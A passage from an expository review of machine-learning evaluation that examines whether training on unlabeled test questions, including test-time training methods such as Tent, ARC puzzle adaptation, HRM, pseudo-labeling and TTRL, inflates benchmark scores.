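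Few people now use a language model by training a classifier on top of it, so Dubey repeated the comparison by training a small set of weights added to Mistral 7B. The unlabeled texts were now complete prompts, with instructions and the names of the possible classes, and the model answered without seeing any labeled examples. Adaptation again raised accuracy, but Dubey detected no test-specific gain, whether the prompts were used one at a time or joined into long sequences. Mistral's original training data may already have included some of these tasks, which would have shrunk both gains.

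Dubey names three uses of test text that the experiments don't cover. Pattern-Exploiting Training has several models guess labels for the test texts, then trains a final classifier on the guesses. A developer could also read the test questions and tailor the model to them by hand. Finally, the test text could be part of a model's initial training, as happens when a benchmark's questions are on the web. The experiments are also limited to tasks that involve judging a single text, which excludes tasks like QNLI, where several test items about the same question constrain each other's answers.

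### Programming tasks

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, used programming tasks to examine exposure during initial training. They distinguished four kinds of contamination, in which the training data contains only the test inputs, only the outputs, both but in separate places, or both together as pairs. Input-only contamination is common in translation between programming languages, because a model may have seen a Java function on GitHub that nobody had translated into the target language.

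They tested two models whose training data are public, LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and StarCoder with 15.5 billion. For the input-only condition, they took 100 Java and 100 Python functions from each model's training data. They then wrote the answers themselves, either a translation into another language or a one-sentence summary, so that the models could not have seen them. As a control, they renamed variables and functions in the same examples, such as changing *fieldName* to *fieldIdentifier*, without changing the logic. If seeing the original function helped, the models should have done better on the originals than on the renamed copies.

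When models had not seen functions together with their descriptions, Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference over five runs between scores on the original functions and on renamed copies. The relative differences ranged from −3.95% to +3.41%. With paired contamination, where models had seen functions and descriptions together, scores on the originals were 5.62% to 21.82% higher for writing code and 6.50% to 18.43% higher for summarizing it. For example, StarCoder's summaries of Java functions were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 100. After seeing only the functions, StarCoder scored 36.67 on the originals and 36.13 on the renamed copies. After seeing functions and summaries together, it scored 47.87 on the originals and 40.42 on the copies.

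Models that saw both the question and the answer, but separately, did no better than models that saw only one. In the translation tasks, the training data contained a function and its equivalent in another language, but in different places. The relative differences ranged from −7.60% to +4.65%, again without a significant gain. Yang and colleagues conclude that scores rise when a model learns the link between a question and its answer, which it can do only if the two appear together.

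The comparison could have missed gains from knowing a function's structure, because renaming changed only about 15% of the tokens in the Java functions taken from LLaMA's training data. A model that benefited from knowing the structure would probably have benefited on the renamed copy too. The paired results do show that the design can detect memorized answers. The study scored outputs only by comparing them with a reference text, without running the code, so it doesn't show whether exposure would change the share of programs that work.

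Yang and colleagues also trained two small models, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) and GPT-2, from scratch on about 160,000 Java functions or 250,000 Python functions. For the contaminated versions, they added the test inputs and removed the same number of other examples. They then fine-tuned every model on up to 100,000 examples of the task for 50 passes. Adding the test inputs made no significant difference, but neither did adding complete pairs of inputs and outputs, which ought to be the easiest kind of leak to detect.

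Heavy fine-tuning explains this, because it wiped out the advantage of training on the pairs. When Yang and colleagues skipped it, GPT-2 models trained on the pairs did far better than clean ones. On translation from Java to C#, they scored 41.48 on one measure of similarity to the reference code, compared with 10.00 for the clean models. Yang and colleagues skipped fine-tuning only for the paired models, so the small models provide little evidence about input-only contamination in a model tested without fine-tuning. The comparisons with LLaMA and StarCoder provide stronger evidence. Based on all these results, Yang and colleagues advise developers that they need not remove partial matches when they clean code from training data. Their evidence does not establish this for small models without heavy fine-tuning.

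### A contrary result from GPT-2

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, report that training on the input text of test items, without the answers, can improve scores. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of general text. One version was trained only on this text, one was also trained on the input text of the test items, and one was also trained on the inputs followed by the evaluation prompt and the correct answer. The table shows each version's average scores over three training runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations in parentheses.

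| Training data | SST-2 (accuracy, %) | MMLU (accuracy, %) | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 48.34 (2.32) | 22.87 (0.09) | 9.07 (0.19) |
| With test text | 54.89 (0.80) | 23.03 (0.05) | 9.78 (0.12) |
| With test text and answers | 51.02 (0.35) | 23.13 (0.09) | 11.45 (0.58) |

In SST-2, a model classifies passages from film reviews as positive or negative. The test text raised the score by 6.6 points, but the scores are close to chance. Of the 67,349 items that Jiang and colleagues used, 55.8% are positive, so a model that cannot tell praise from criticism can score anything from 44.2% to 55.8%, depending on how often it answers "positive". All three scores lie in that range. The extra text may have shifted the model's preference between the two words without teaching it anything about the reviews. That could also explain why adding the answers lowered the score by 3.9 points. Jiang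 and colleagues suggest instead that the prompts and answers added noise, since the reviews are short and the model is sensitive to how a prompt is worded.

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, was too hard for these models. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, and always choosing A would score about 22.9%, almost exactly the clean model's score. Differences of 0.16 and 0.26 points around that level are little evidence of what would happen with a model that can answer some of the questions.

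The experiment also has no fresh-text control. Jiang and colleagues compared models that had trained on the test's film reviews with models that had not, so the 6.6 points are at best the total gain from that training. Training on a similar number of other film reviews might have raised scores as much. Dubey's adaptation gains were 2.2 to 6.3 points, so the SST-2 result would not contradict Dubey even if the whole gain were real.

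Yang and colleagues make three criticisms of the study by Jiang and colleagues. All of the tasks are in English, so inputs and outputs resemble each other more than they do in programming tasks. Jiang and colleagues averaged only three runs and did no significance tests. They also used only GPT-2. They later trained a larger GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, but only to study contamination that included the answers.

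On SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD, scores rose at first as Jiang and colleagues added copies of the test data, but began to fall at around ten copies. With 20 copies, some scores were below those of the clean model. This agrees with Dubey's finding that overtraining does harm, though Jiang and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for every data set and that the turning point may depend on the size of the model and of its training data.

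### When the question contains the answer

Guessing is a less likely explanation for the SQuAD result. Each SQuAD question is about a Wikipedia passage, and the answer is a phrase copied from that passage. F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. Training on the test text alone raised F1 by 0.71 points, about 30% of the 2.38-point gain that Jiang and colleagues obtained by including the answers.

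In a task like this, the input text includes the answer. If a passage says that the Clifton Suspension Bridge opened in 1864, next-token training on the passage rewards the model for producing "1864" after "opened in". The model still has to work out which phrase answers the question, because the answer key is missing, but it has practised producing the right words. This advantage is probably limited if the model also sees the passage during the test, since a model that reads well could copy the phrase. GPT-2 at this size reads badly, and even the version OpenAI released scores only 15.09. Training on the passage should matter much more if the evaluator withheld it during the test.

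News summaries are a similar case, since a summary reuses the article's names and phrases. Jiang and colleagues tested their models on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. The score rose from 24.76 to 26.84 when the training data included the articles, and to 28.80 when it also included the reference summaries. The articles alone gave about half of the full gain, but that fraction is very uncertain because the clean models' scores had a standard deviation of 1.33 between seeds. Training on the articles also lowered automatic ratings of the summaries' coherence and relevance, so the models may have become better at reproducing the articles' words without becoming better at summarizing.

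The text of a multiple-choice question often includes the correct answer and several wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues put the MMLU answer choices in the training text, but training on an unmarked list makes all four options more familiar without favoring the right one. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large collections of text, therefore classifies a page with the question and its options but no correct answer as question-only. Its developers still think such pages could inflate scores.

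Seeing a question without its answer doesn't always raise scores measurably, even when the two share words. The names in a program often reappear in its summary, yet LLaMA and StarCoder did no better at summarizing functions they had seen than at summarizing copies with the names changed.

### Translation with 8 billion parameters

In a translation test, the source sentence contains the whole meaning of the answer but hardly any of its words. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), Kocyigit and Briakou ran a controlled translation experiment with larger models, of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They added test material to the training data: source sentences, reference translations, or both. They scored the models with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

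The next table averages one set of their results over 13 translation directions, such as English to German.

| Material added to the training data | 1B model: average change in BLEU | 8B model: average change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentences only | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Reference translations only | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Both together | +3.4 | +8.0 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on source sentences alone lowered its score in eight translation directions, by up to 1.17 (English to Russian), and raised it in five, by up to 0.69 (English to Japanese). Training on complete pairs raised the score in every direction, by between 3.42 and 11.28. Across all their experiments, Kocyigit and Briakou found that pairs could add up to 30 BLEU points to the larger model's score and inflated it 2.5 times as much as the smaller model's. They describe the effects of sources or references alone as smaller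 and less consistent.

In these results, larger models gained more from exposure to pairs, as might be expected if they memorize more, but not from exposure to source sentences. The 8-billion-parameter model is the largest in any of these experiments that deliberately added test questions to training data. The largest model in a comparison of seen and altered questions is the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA. Both are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and neither experiment included long reasoning before an answer. A model that can solve a problem given enough time might use an exposed question in ways these models could not, such as by working out the answer and then training on it.

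### Questions that are already on the web

Researchers who did not train a model themselves can only compare test items that were probably in its training data with items that probably were not. In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) searched the web for the items in six multiple-choice benchmarks and checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the training data for language models.

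| Benchmark | Items | Question found without answer | Question found with answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (challenge set) | 1,172 | 4.5% | 24.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| C-Eval | 1,346 | 5.1% | 40.6% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.4% | 12.0% |
| MMLU | 13,987 | 4.8% | 24.3% |

Of the 6,310 matching items, 849 (13%) appeared without an answer. The true share may be higher, because Li and colleagues included the correct answer in each search query, which favors pages that contain it.

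Li and colleagues scored models with up to 70 billion parameters on clean and contaminated items. Most models did best on items that had appeared with their answers. Llama 2 70B scored higher on contaminated items than on clean ones by 6 points on HellaSwag and 11 points on ARC, while MMLU showed no consistent difference. Li and colleagues did not score question-only items separately but grouped them with the far more numerous items that had answers, so the size of any question-only gain is unknown.

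Even a separate score would be hard to interpret. Questions that people copy onto many websites may be easier, or may concern facts that the web covers well, so a model could do better on them without having seen them. The injection experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose which items the model sees.

Other searches also find that most leaked items come with answers. *Infini-gram mini* found both the question and the correct answer, word for word, for a large majority of the contaminated items it detected. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a base model that answered a programming problem and then wrote out the next four problems of the test in their original order, each with its reference solution, and reproduced the misspelling "examble".

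### Protein sequences

Biologists face the same issue on a larger scale. A protein language model trains on amino acid sequences, usually by filling in hidden amino acids, much as BERT fills in hidden words. Researchers then fine-tune it on laboratory measurements to predict a property such as the temperature at which a protein loses its shape. The initial training includes none of these measurements, which are the answers, but it often covers nearly every known sequence, including those in the test.

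Researchers usually don't count this as contamination. *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025) suggests that this is because they consider protein sequences far enough removed from the properties they want to predict. *TMbed* (2022), which presents a program that finds proteins embedded in cell membranes, argues instead that a fair test has to match the conditions of later use, and that the proteins biologists will want to classify are mostly known sequences already in the training data. By this argument, the score fairly predicts performance on known proteins, but not on new ones that resemble nothing in the training data.

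Estimates of the effect vary. *UDSMProt* (2020) computed a common input feature, a summary of which amino acids occur at each position in related proteins, with and without the test proteins in the database. The model always did slightly better when they were included. Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining*, reported a larger effect for predictions of melting points. They compared an ordinary test split with one whose test proteins were unlike any in the initial training data, and found that overlap distorted measured performance by 11.1% on average. Some of that difference may not come from overlap, since proteins unlike any in the training data are probably harder to predict anyway.

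In *A flaw in using pretrained protein language models*, Szymborski and Emad (2026) trained small protein models with and without a data leak and compared their scores on the same task. According to the Emad COMBINE Lab, the leaky data set included proteins from the test. The leak raised scores for predicting whether two proteins interact, but not necessarily for assigning keywords to single proteins. The effect of seeing the same kind of material therefore depends on the task.

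*Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* (2026) provides the clearest sign of a gain from inputs alone. The study divided proteins into training, validation and test sets with no detectable evolutionary relationship between them. It then varied how much of the initial training data overlapped with the test set, while keeping the model design, computing power and later training on labels the same. More overlap substantially improved how well the model detected domains, the functional units of proteins, in the test set. Its performance on the validation set hardly changed, so the improvement did not carry over to unrelated proteins.

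This differs from the results for text classification, plausibly because evolution tends to preserve the amino acids that a protein needs to work. A model that learns which positions vary within a family therefore also learns something about what the protein does. In the earlier notation, *p*(*x*) contains a lot of information about *p*(*y* | *x*). The gain may still not be strictly test-specific, because other members of the same families might have helped as much as the exact test sequences. The validation proteins can't be used to check this, since they were unrelated to the test proteins. Checking it would take a third model, trained on relatives of the test proteins but not on the test proteins themselves.

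## Updating the model during the test

In all of these experiments, training on the exposed questions ended before the test began. *Test-time training* instead changes a model's parameters after a test input arrives and before the model answers it. The evaluator withholds the correct answer, so training has to use a loss that can be computed without it.

Write θ for the parameters at the start of the test, *L*(*x*; θ) for a loss that depends only on the input *x*, and η for the size of each adjustment. The procedure has four steps:

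1. An input *x* arrives.
2. The program computes *L*(*x*; θ).
3. It changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, θ′ = θ − η∇*L*(*x*; θ), and may repeat this several times.
4. The model answers *x* using θ′.

The program can then restore θ before the next input or continue from θ′. Some recent methods build the loss from the model's own majority answers (test-time reinforcement learning) or train on other problems that resemble the question (test-time curricula). The earliest methods for neural networks used simpler losses and worked on photographs.

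### Early methods for damaged photographs

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, wanted classifiers trained on clean photographs to work on noisy or blurred ones. Their network has two outputs that share its early layers. One identifies the object in a picture, and the other predicts whether the program has rotated the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotations need no human labels because the program makes them itself. The network first learns both tasks on the training photographs. When a test photograph arrives, the program makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies, rotates them, and trains the shared layers on the rotation task for ten steps. The network then identifies the object.

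This helps only if changes that make the model better at judging rotation also make it better at naming objects. On video frames, updating raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left accuracy on airplanes at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues note that the rotation task is less meaningful for airplanes.

Updating also had little effect on undamaged pictures, which resemble the training data and so give the model little to adapt to. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it lowered the error rate only from 8.1% to 7.9%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, Sun and colleagues also ran a version that kept its changes from one picture to the next. Its accuracy on damaged photographs was still rising towards the end of the 50,000 test pictures, but its accuracy on the clean originals showed no trend.

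A second method needs no loss at all. Many image networks use *batch normalization*, which rescales the signals inside each layer by subtracting a mean and dividing by a measure of spread. Both normally come from the training photographs, and fog or noise changes the signals so that the old values no longer fit. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed them from the test photographs. With *n* test photographs, the new mean is

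μ = (*N* μ_train + *n* μ_test) / (*N* + *n*)

where *N* sets how much weight the training mean keeps. The variance follows the same formula.

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity, to 50,000 photographs. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified 39.2% of the damaged photographs correctly with its original statistics and 48.6% with statistics recomputed on batches of eight photographs. Recomputing the statistics on all 50,000 photographs with the same damage raised accuracy to 50.7%, so batches of eight gave 9.4 of the 11.5 percentage points gained.

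Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, combined recomputed statistics with a loss based on the model's confidence. If the model gives class *c* the probability *p*_c, the loss is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*_c log *p*_c

A model that gives two classes 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one that gives them 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Wang and colleagues chose entropy as the loss to minimize because lower entropy means more confident predictions, which are more often correct. With a single picture, the model could minimize the loss by putting all its probability on the class it already favored, which would leave its answer unchanged. Tent therefore makes one adjustment for a whole batch of pictures, usually 64 or 128. It trains only the scales and shifts in the normalization layers, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters.

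The table gives percentage error rates on the most severe damage to CIFAR-10 and to CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| Rotation prediction | 17.5 | 45.0 |
| Recomputed statistics | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| Training on confident pseudo-labels | 15.7 | 41.2 |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 |

On ImageNet-C, recomputing the statistics gave an error rate of 49.9%. Tent reduced it to 44.0% when it made one pass through the photographs and classified each batch before updating on it. When it updated on all the photographs before classifying any, the error rate fell to 42.3%. Seeing the whole test in advance therefore lowered the error rate by 1.7 points, though part of that gain probably came from having more photographs to learn from, regardless of whether they were in the test.

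Tent can also lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained one model on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. It got 71.3% of them wrong without adaptation and 79.8% wrong with Tent, plausibly because Tent made the model more confident in its favored answers, which were usually wrong. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a 2024 survey, describes two other problems from later work: updating on high-entropy inputs can lower accuracy, and errors can accumulate as the updates continue.

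Broader training can remove the benefit. Schneider and colleagues measured error relative to an older network, so lower scores are better. Recomputing the statistics reduced the score from 66.6 to 56.7 for a network trained only on ImageNet. For the same design pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the score barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. These three methods are now mostly of historical interest, and their gains of 10 to 30 points on damaged photographs are a poor guide to what a broadly trained model would gain on an ordinary benchmark.

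### One input or the whole test

If the program restores θ after every answer, each answer depends only on its own question. Updating and answering together are then one fixed function from questions to answers, as in a model that never changes. The average test score is an unbiased estimate of the score on new questions, because the program would update on each of them in the same way. A user who sends one question gets the same benefit, so the gain is better performance, not inflation.

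Simply comparing *T* with *F* would be misleading here, because a model that adapted to fresh questions and then stopped changing would miss the benefit of updating on the question it is answering. *T* − *F* would be positive even if the score predicted performance on new questions well. The right control is to run the whole procedure, including the updates, on questions the developer has never had.

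If the program updates on the whole test before answering, each answer may depend on the other questions. The score then applies to users who have many related inputs, like the team with the archive of reviews, but not to someone who asks a chatbot a single question. Schneider and colleagues give as examples a medical scanner and a car in a sandstorm, which both produce many images with the same defect.

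Starting each update from the previous input's θ′ is an intermediate case. A service could learn from its users' past questions in this way, though the benefit would depend on how similar successive questions are. The method has an advantage on ImageNet-C because the model is tested on one kind of damage at a time.

The photograph experiments suggest that a program can get much of the benefit without seeing the whole test. Rotation training raised average accuracy on the video frames from 42.4% to 45.2% when the program restored the parameters after each frame, and to 45.4% when it kept the changes. Sun and colleagues also tested a method that used every unlabeled test picture during its main training. Its error rate averaged 22.6% across the 15 kinds of severe damage to CIFAR-10. Rotation training that kept its changes averaged 20.4%, although it had seen only the pictures up to the one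 it was classifying. Sun and colleagues suggest that the method with all the test pictures did worse because it also had to classify clean pictures well.

Users benefit from these updates only if the developer also runs them on users' questions. If a model trains for half an hour on each test question but the product answers immediately without that training, the score overstates how well the product works for users.

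### ARC puzzles and their solved examples

The main modern case is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of colored grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It may submit two answers, and the usual score, *pass@2*, is the share of puzzles for which one of them matches exactly. The original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training puzzles and 400 public evaluation puzzles, as well as hidden ones.

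An ARC puzzle includes demonstrations with their answers, and only the last output grid is missing. Gains from training on these demonstrations are therefore weak evidence of how much a developer could gain from unlabeled questions alone.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained Llama language models on each puzzle separately. For a puzzle with four demonstrations, their program makes four practice puzzles with known answers by hiding each demonstration's output in turn and presenting the other three demonstrations as examples. It then reorders the demonstrations and flips, rotates and recolors the grids to produce up to 250 practice puzzles. The program uses these to train a small set of weights added to the model, called an adapter. The model then solves several transformed versions of the real puzzle,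 and the program reverses the transformations on its answers and submits the two most common.

On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. The model without updates had the same demonstrations in its prompt, so the 28.8-point gain came from how the program used them, including the vote, rather than from extra information.

Akyürek and colleagues tested a model with 1 billion parameters on 80 of the puzzles, removing parts of the method one at a time. The paper gives some of the results as percentages, but the sizes of the drops make sense only if those figures are numbers of puzzles.

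| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No loss on the examples within each practice puzzle | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Separate input–output pairs instead of practice puzzles | 18 |
| No flips, rotations or recoloring | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The shared adapter, trained on the demonstrations of all the puzzles together, solved seven fewer puzzles than separate adapters did, so having the whole test at once was a disadvantage here. Akyürek and colleagues attribute this to the format that all ARC puzzles share, which makes it hard for a single adapter to distinguish them and leads to conflicting adjustments.

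Sharing an adapter instead improved the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, for which they supplied ten solved examples each. Sharing helped because the instructions make these tasks easy to distinguish, and practice on one can help with another. Even with separate adapters, test-time training raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Twelve tasks improved by at least 2 points and two got worse by at least as much, including evaluating Boolean expressions, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

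Scores on hidden puzzles show whether the ARC gains carry over to new questions. Akyürek and colleagues combined their method with a system that writes programs, and this ensemble scored 61.9% on the public evaluation puzzles but 47.5% on hidden ones. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, accepts a gap of up to 10 points when it verifies a score, and this gap was 14.4 points. ARC Prize says that the public puzzles are easier, while Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data. They also acknowledge that they tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles and that Llama's original training data may have included public puzzles. None of these explanations is evidence against the updates, which a system can also make on hidden puzzles. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that test-time training roughly tripled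 another system's score on ARC's private puzzles, which the system's developers had never seen.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Some small ARC models mix the demonstrations of all the evaluation puzzles into their main training. The best known is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient released in June 2025. It attracted wide attention because it scored 41% on the public evaluation puzzles with only 27 million parameters. Sapient attributed the score to a design inspired by the brain.

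HRM trained on the demonstrations of 960 puzzles: the 400 training puzzles, 160 from a related collection, and the 400 evaluation puzzles. Each puzzle has an identifier, with a separate version of the identifier for each rotation or recoloring. During the test, the model receives the new grid and the identifier but none of the demonstrations. It therefore has to learn each puzzle's rule during training and retrieve it using the identifier.

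In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize tested where HRM's score came from. Replacing its brain-inspired design with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 points. The team then trained HRM on only the demonstrations from the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out the other 560 puzzles, and it still scored 31%, about three quarters of the original score.

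The other quarter also depended on those demonstrations. HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier it has never trained on, so without them it would have no score. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, a 2025 technical note, shows that a smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), also depends on identifiers. Its accuracy fell to zero when it was given a blank or random one during the test.

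ARC Prize does not regard this as leakage, because HRM never trained on the output grids that count towards the score. It also ran HRM on 100 hidden puzzles, and the model scored 32% after training on their demonstrations during the run. ARC Prize considers the nine-point drop to be on the high side of normal variation, and estimates that a model fitted to the public puzzles might have fallen to 10% or less. HRM's procedure thus works on new puzzles. The score is a reasonable forecast for someone who has 100 puzzles with solved examples, and who can wait nine hours for the run and pay $1.48 per puzzle.

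HRM would probably score lower if it trained on only one puzzle at a time, because even the 31% version could learn from similarities between the 400 evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize guessed that it would score about 21%, the score of another system that trains this way, but did not run the experiment.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, applied test-time training to two other small models, TRM and an image-based model called VARC. Each model started either untrained or already trained on the 400 training puzzles. It was then updated on one evaluation puzzle at a time and reset to its starting point before the next. The table gives the best pass@2 for each, in percent.

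| Model | One puzzle's demonstrations only | With earlier training on the training puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| TRM (7 million parameters) | 19.6 | 37.5 |
| VARC (18 million parameters) | 35.5 | 40.0 |

VARC got most of its score from a single puzzle's demonstrations, whereas TRM needed the earlier training for almost half of its score. More training on each puzzle improved the score in every comparison, typically by 5 or 6 points. But the longer updates took 22 to 30 minutes per puzzle on an A100 data-center chip. Few services would spend that long on one question, so users would rarely get the full gain.

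TRM's developers had reported 44.6% after training on all the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations together, 7.1 points above its best score in Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's tests. The two training set-ups differ in other ways, and Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each configuration only once, so the difference does not isolate the effect of training on the whole test. Whole-set training can be far cheaper. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the withheld outputs hidden, in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

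### What ARC's rules allow

Neither ARC Prize's general rules for its 2026 competition nor its page for the puzzle track, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, mentions test-time training. They require open-source code and prohibit internet access during scoring. The policy for verifying scores outside the competition has no rule on test-time training either, but ARC Prize may remove a score or ban a developer for "targeting our evaluation sets". That phrase presumably covers preparing a system in advance for particular evaluation puzzles. It can hardly cover training on demonstrations the system receives during the run, since ARC Prize verified HRM's score after that kind of training.

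Competitors use test-time training openly. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), lists it among the techniques of the top three entries of 2025. That year's winner scored 24.03% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%, and attributes the year's progress partly to test-time adaptation.

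Large commercial models now do as well without a separate training step. ARC Prize sends them a puzzle and receives a grid in return. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026.

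## Training on the model's own majority answers

The ARC methods could train on solved examples because every puzzle includes some. Most benchmark questions include none, so a developer who wants to train on them has to supply the answers. The easiest way is to have the model answer each exposed question, then train it on those answers as if they were correct.

### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

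Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, described a simple version for image classifiers. The network trains on labeled and unlabeled images together. For each unlabeled image, the program takes the class that the network currently considers most likely and uses it as the label. It guesses again after every update. The loss has two parts:

loss = (loss on true labels) + α × (loss on pseudo-labels)

The weight α starts at 0 and later rises to 3, so the network first learns from true labels alone. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network trained on 600 labeled images misread 8.57% of the test digits. Adding pseudo-labels for other images in the training set lowered the error to 5.03%. With 3,000 labeled images, the error fell from 3.72% to 2.80%. None of the unlabeled images came from the test set, so these are adaptation gains.

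Training on a guess makes the network more confident in that guess. Lee showed that this training has the same effect as minimizing entropy, the loss that Tent later used on damaged photographs, and that it relies on the cluster assumption.

It can also reinforce the network's mistakes. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, training on that label raises the probability it gives to 1. Researchers call this *confirmation bias*. Keeping only the most confident guesses removes many errors, but not the ones the network makes confidently.

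Competitors on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, often apply the method to the test set. Packt's *Pseudo-labeling*, from a handbook for competitors, advises adding the test examples with the most trusted predictions to the training data, but warns that this may not change the score or may lower it. Reports of scores before and after are rare. *A Semi-Supervised ViT Approach* describes a competitor's image classifier, which scored 0.93 after training on 682 labeled images. The competitor then pseudo-labeled about 113 test images, chosen by clustering and by a confidence of at least 0.96, retrained the classifier, and scored 0.97. The final entry also combined the predictions of ten models, which usually helps on its own, so it is unknown how much of the 0.04 gain came from pseudo-labeling.

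Organizers disagree about whether to allow pseudo-labeling. DrivenData, another contest site, forbids it by default because participants must process each test example without information from the others. The sponsor of one contest there permitted it after the user maksimovka asked about it in *Pseudo labeling allowance*.

### Majority votes as rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, extended the idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, uses no labeled examples at all. It works as follows:

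1. The model writes 64 responses to an exposed question, and the program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the responses. It gives a reward of 1 to each one whose answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
4. It changes the model's parameters to make the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely.
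5. It goes through all the questions in this way many times, taking a new vote each time.

In step 4, the program subtracts the question's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose 12 of the 32 responses match the pseudo-label. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each matching response gets a weight of +1.29 and each of the others gets −0.77. If all 32 match, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

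Zuo and colleagues trained each model on one benchmark at a time, then scored it on the same questions. They used three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500) and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model went through the 30 questions of AIME 2024 eighty times and the 500 questions of MATH-500 ten times. The table gives pass@1 in percent, before and after training.

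| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
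| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The mathematics scores rose by 5 to 40 points, far more than any gain from training on question text. GPQA-Diamond scores changed by −1.4 to +4.9 points. The table gives total gains and doesn't show how much of them depended on having these exact questions, because researchers dispute some of the starting scores and training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others.

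Models already trained extensively in reasoning also improved. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, but Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to 0% on the same test. The method needs a model that already finds the right answer some of the time. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its score rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest questions but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest.

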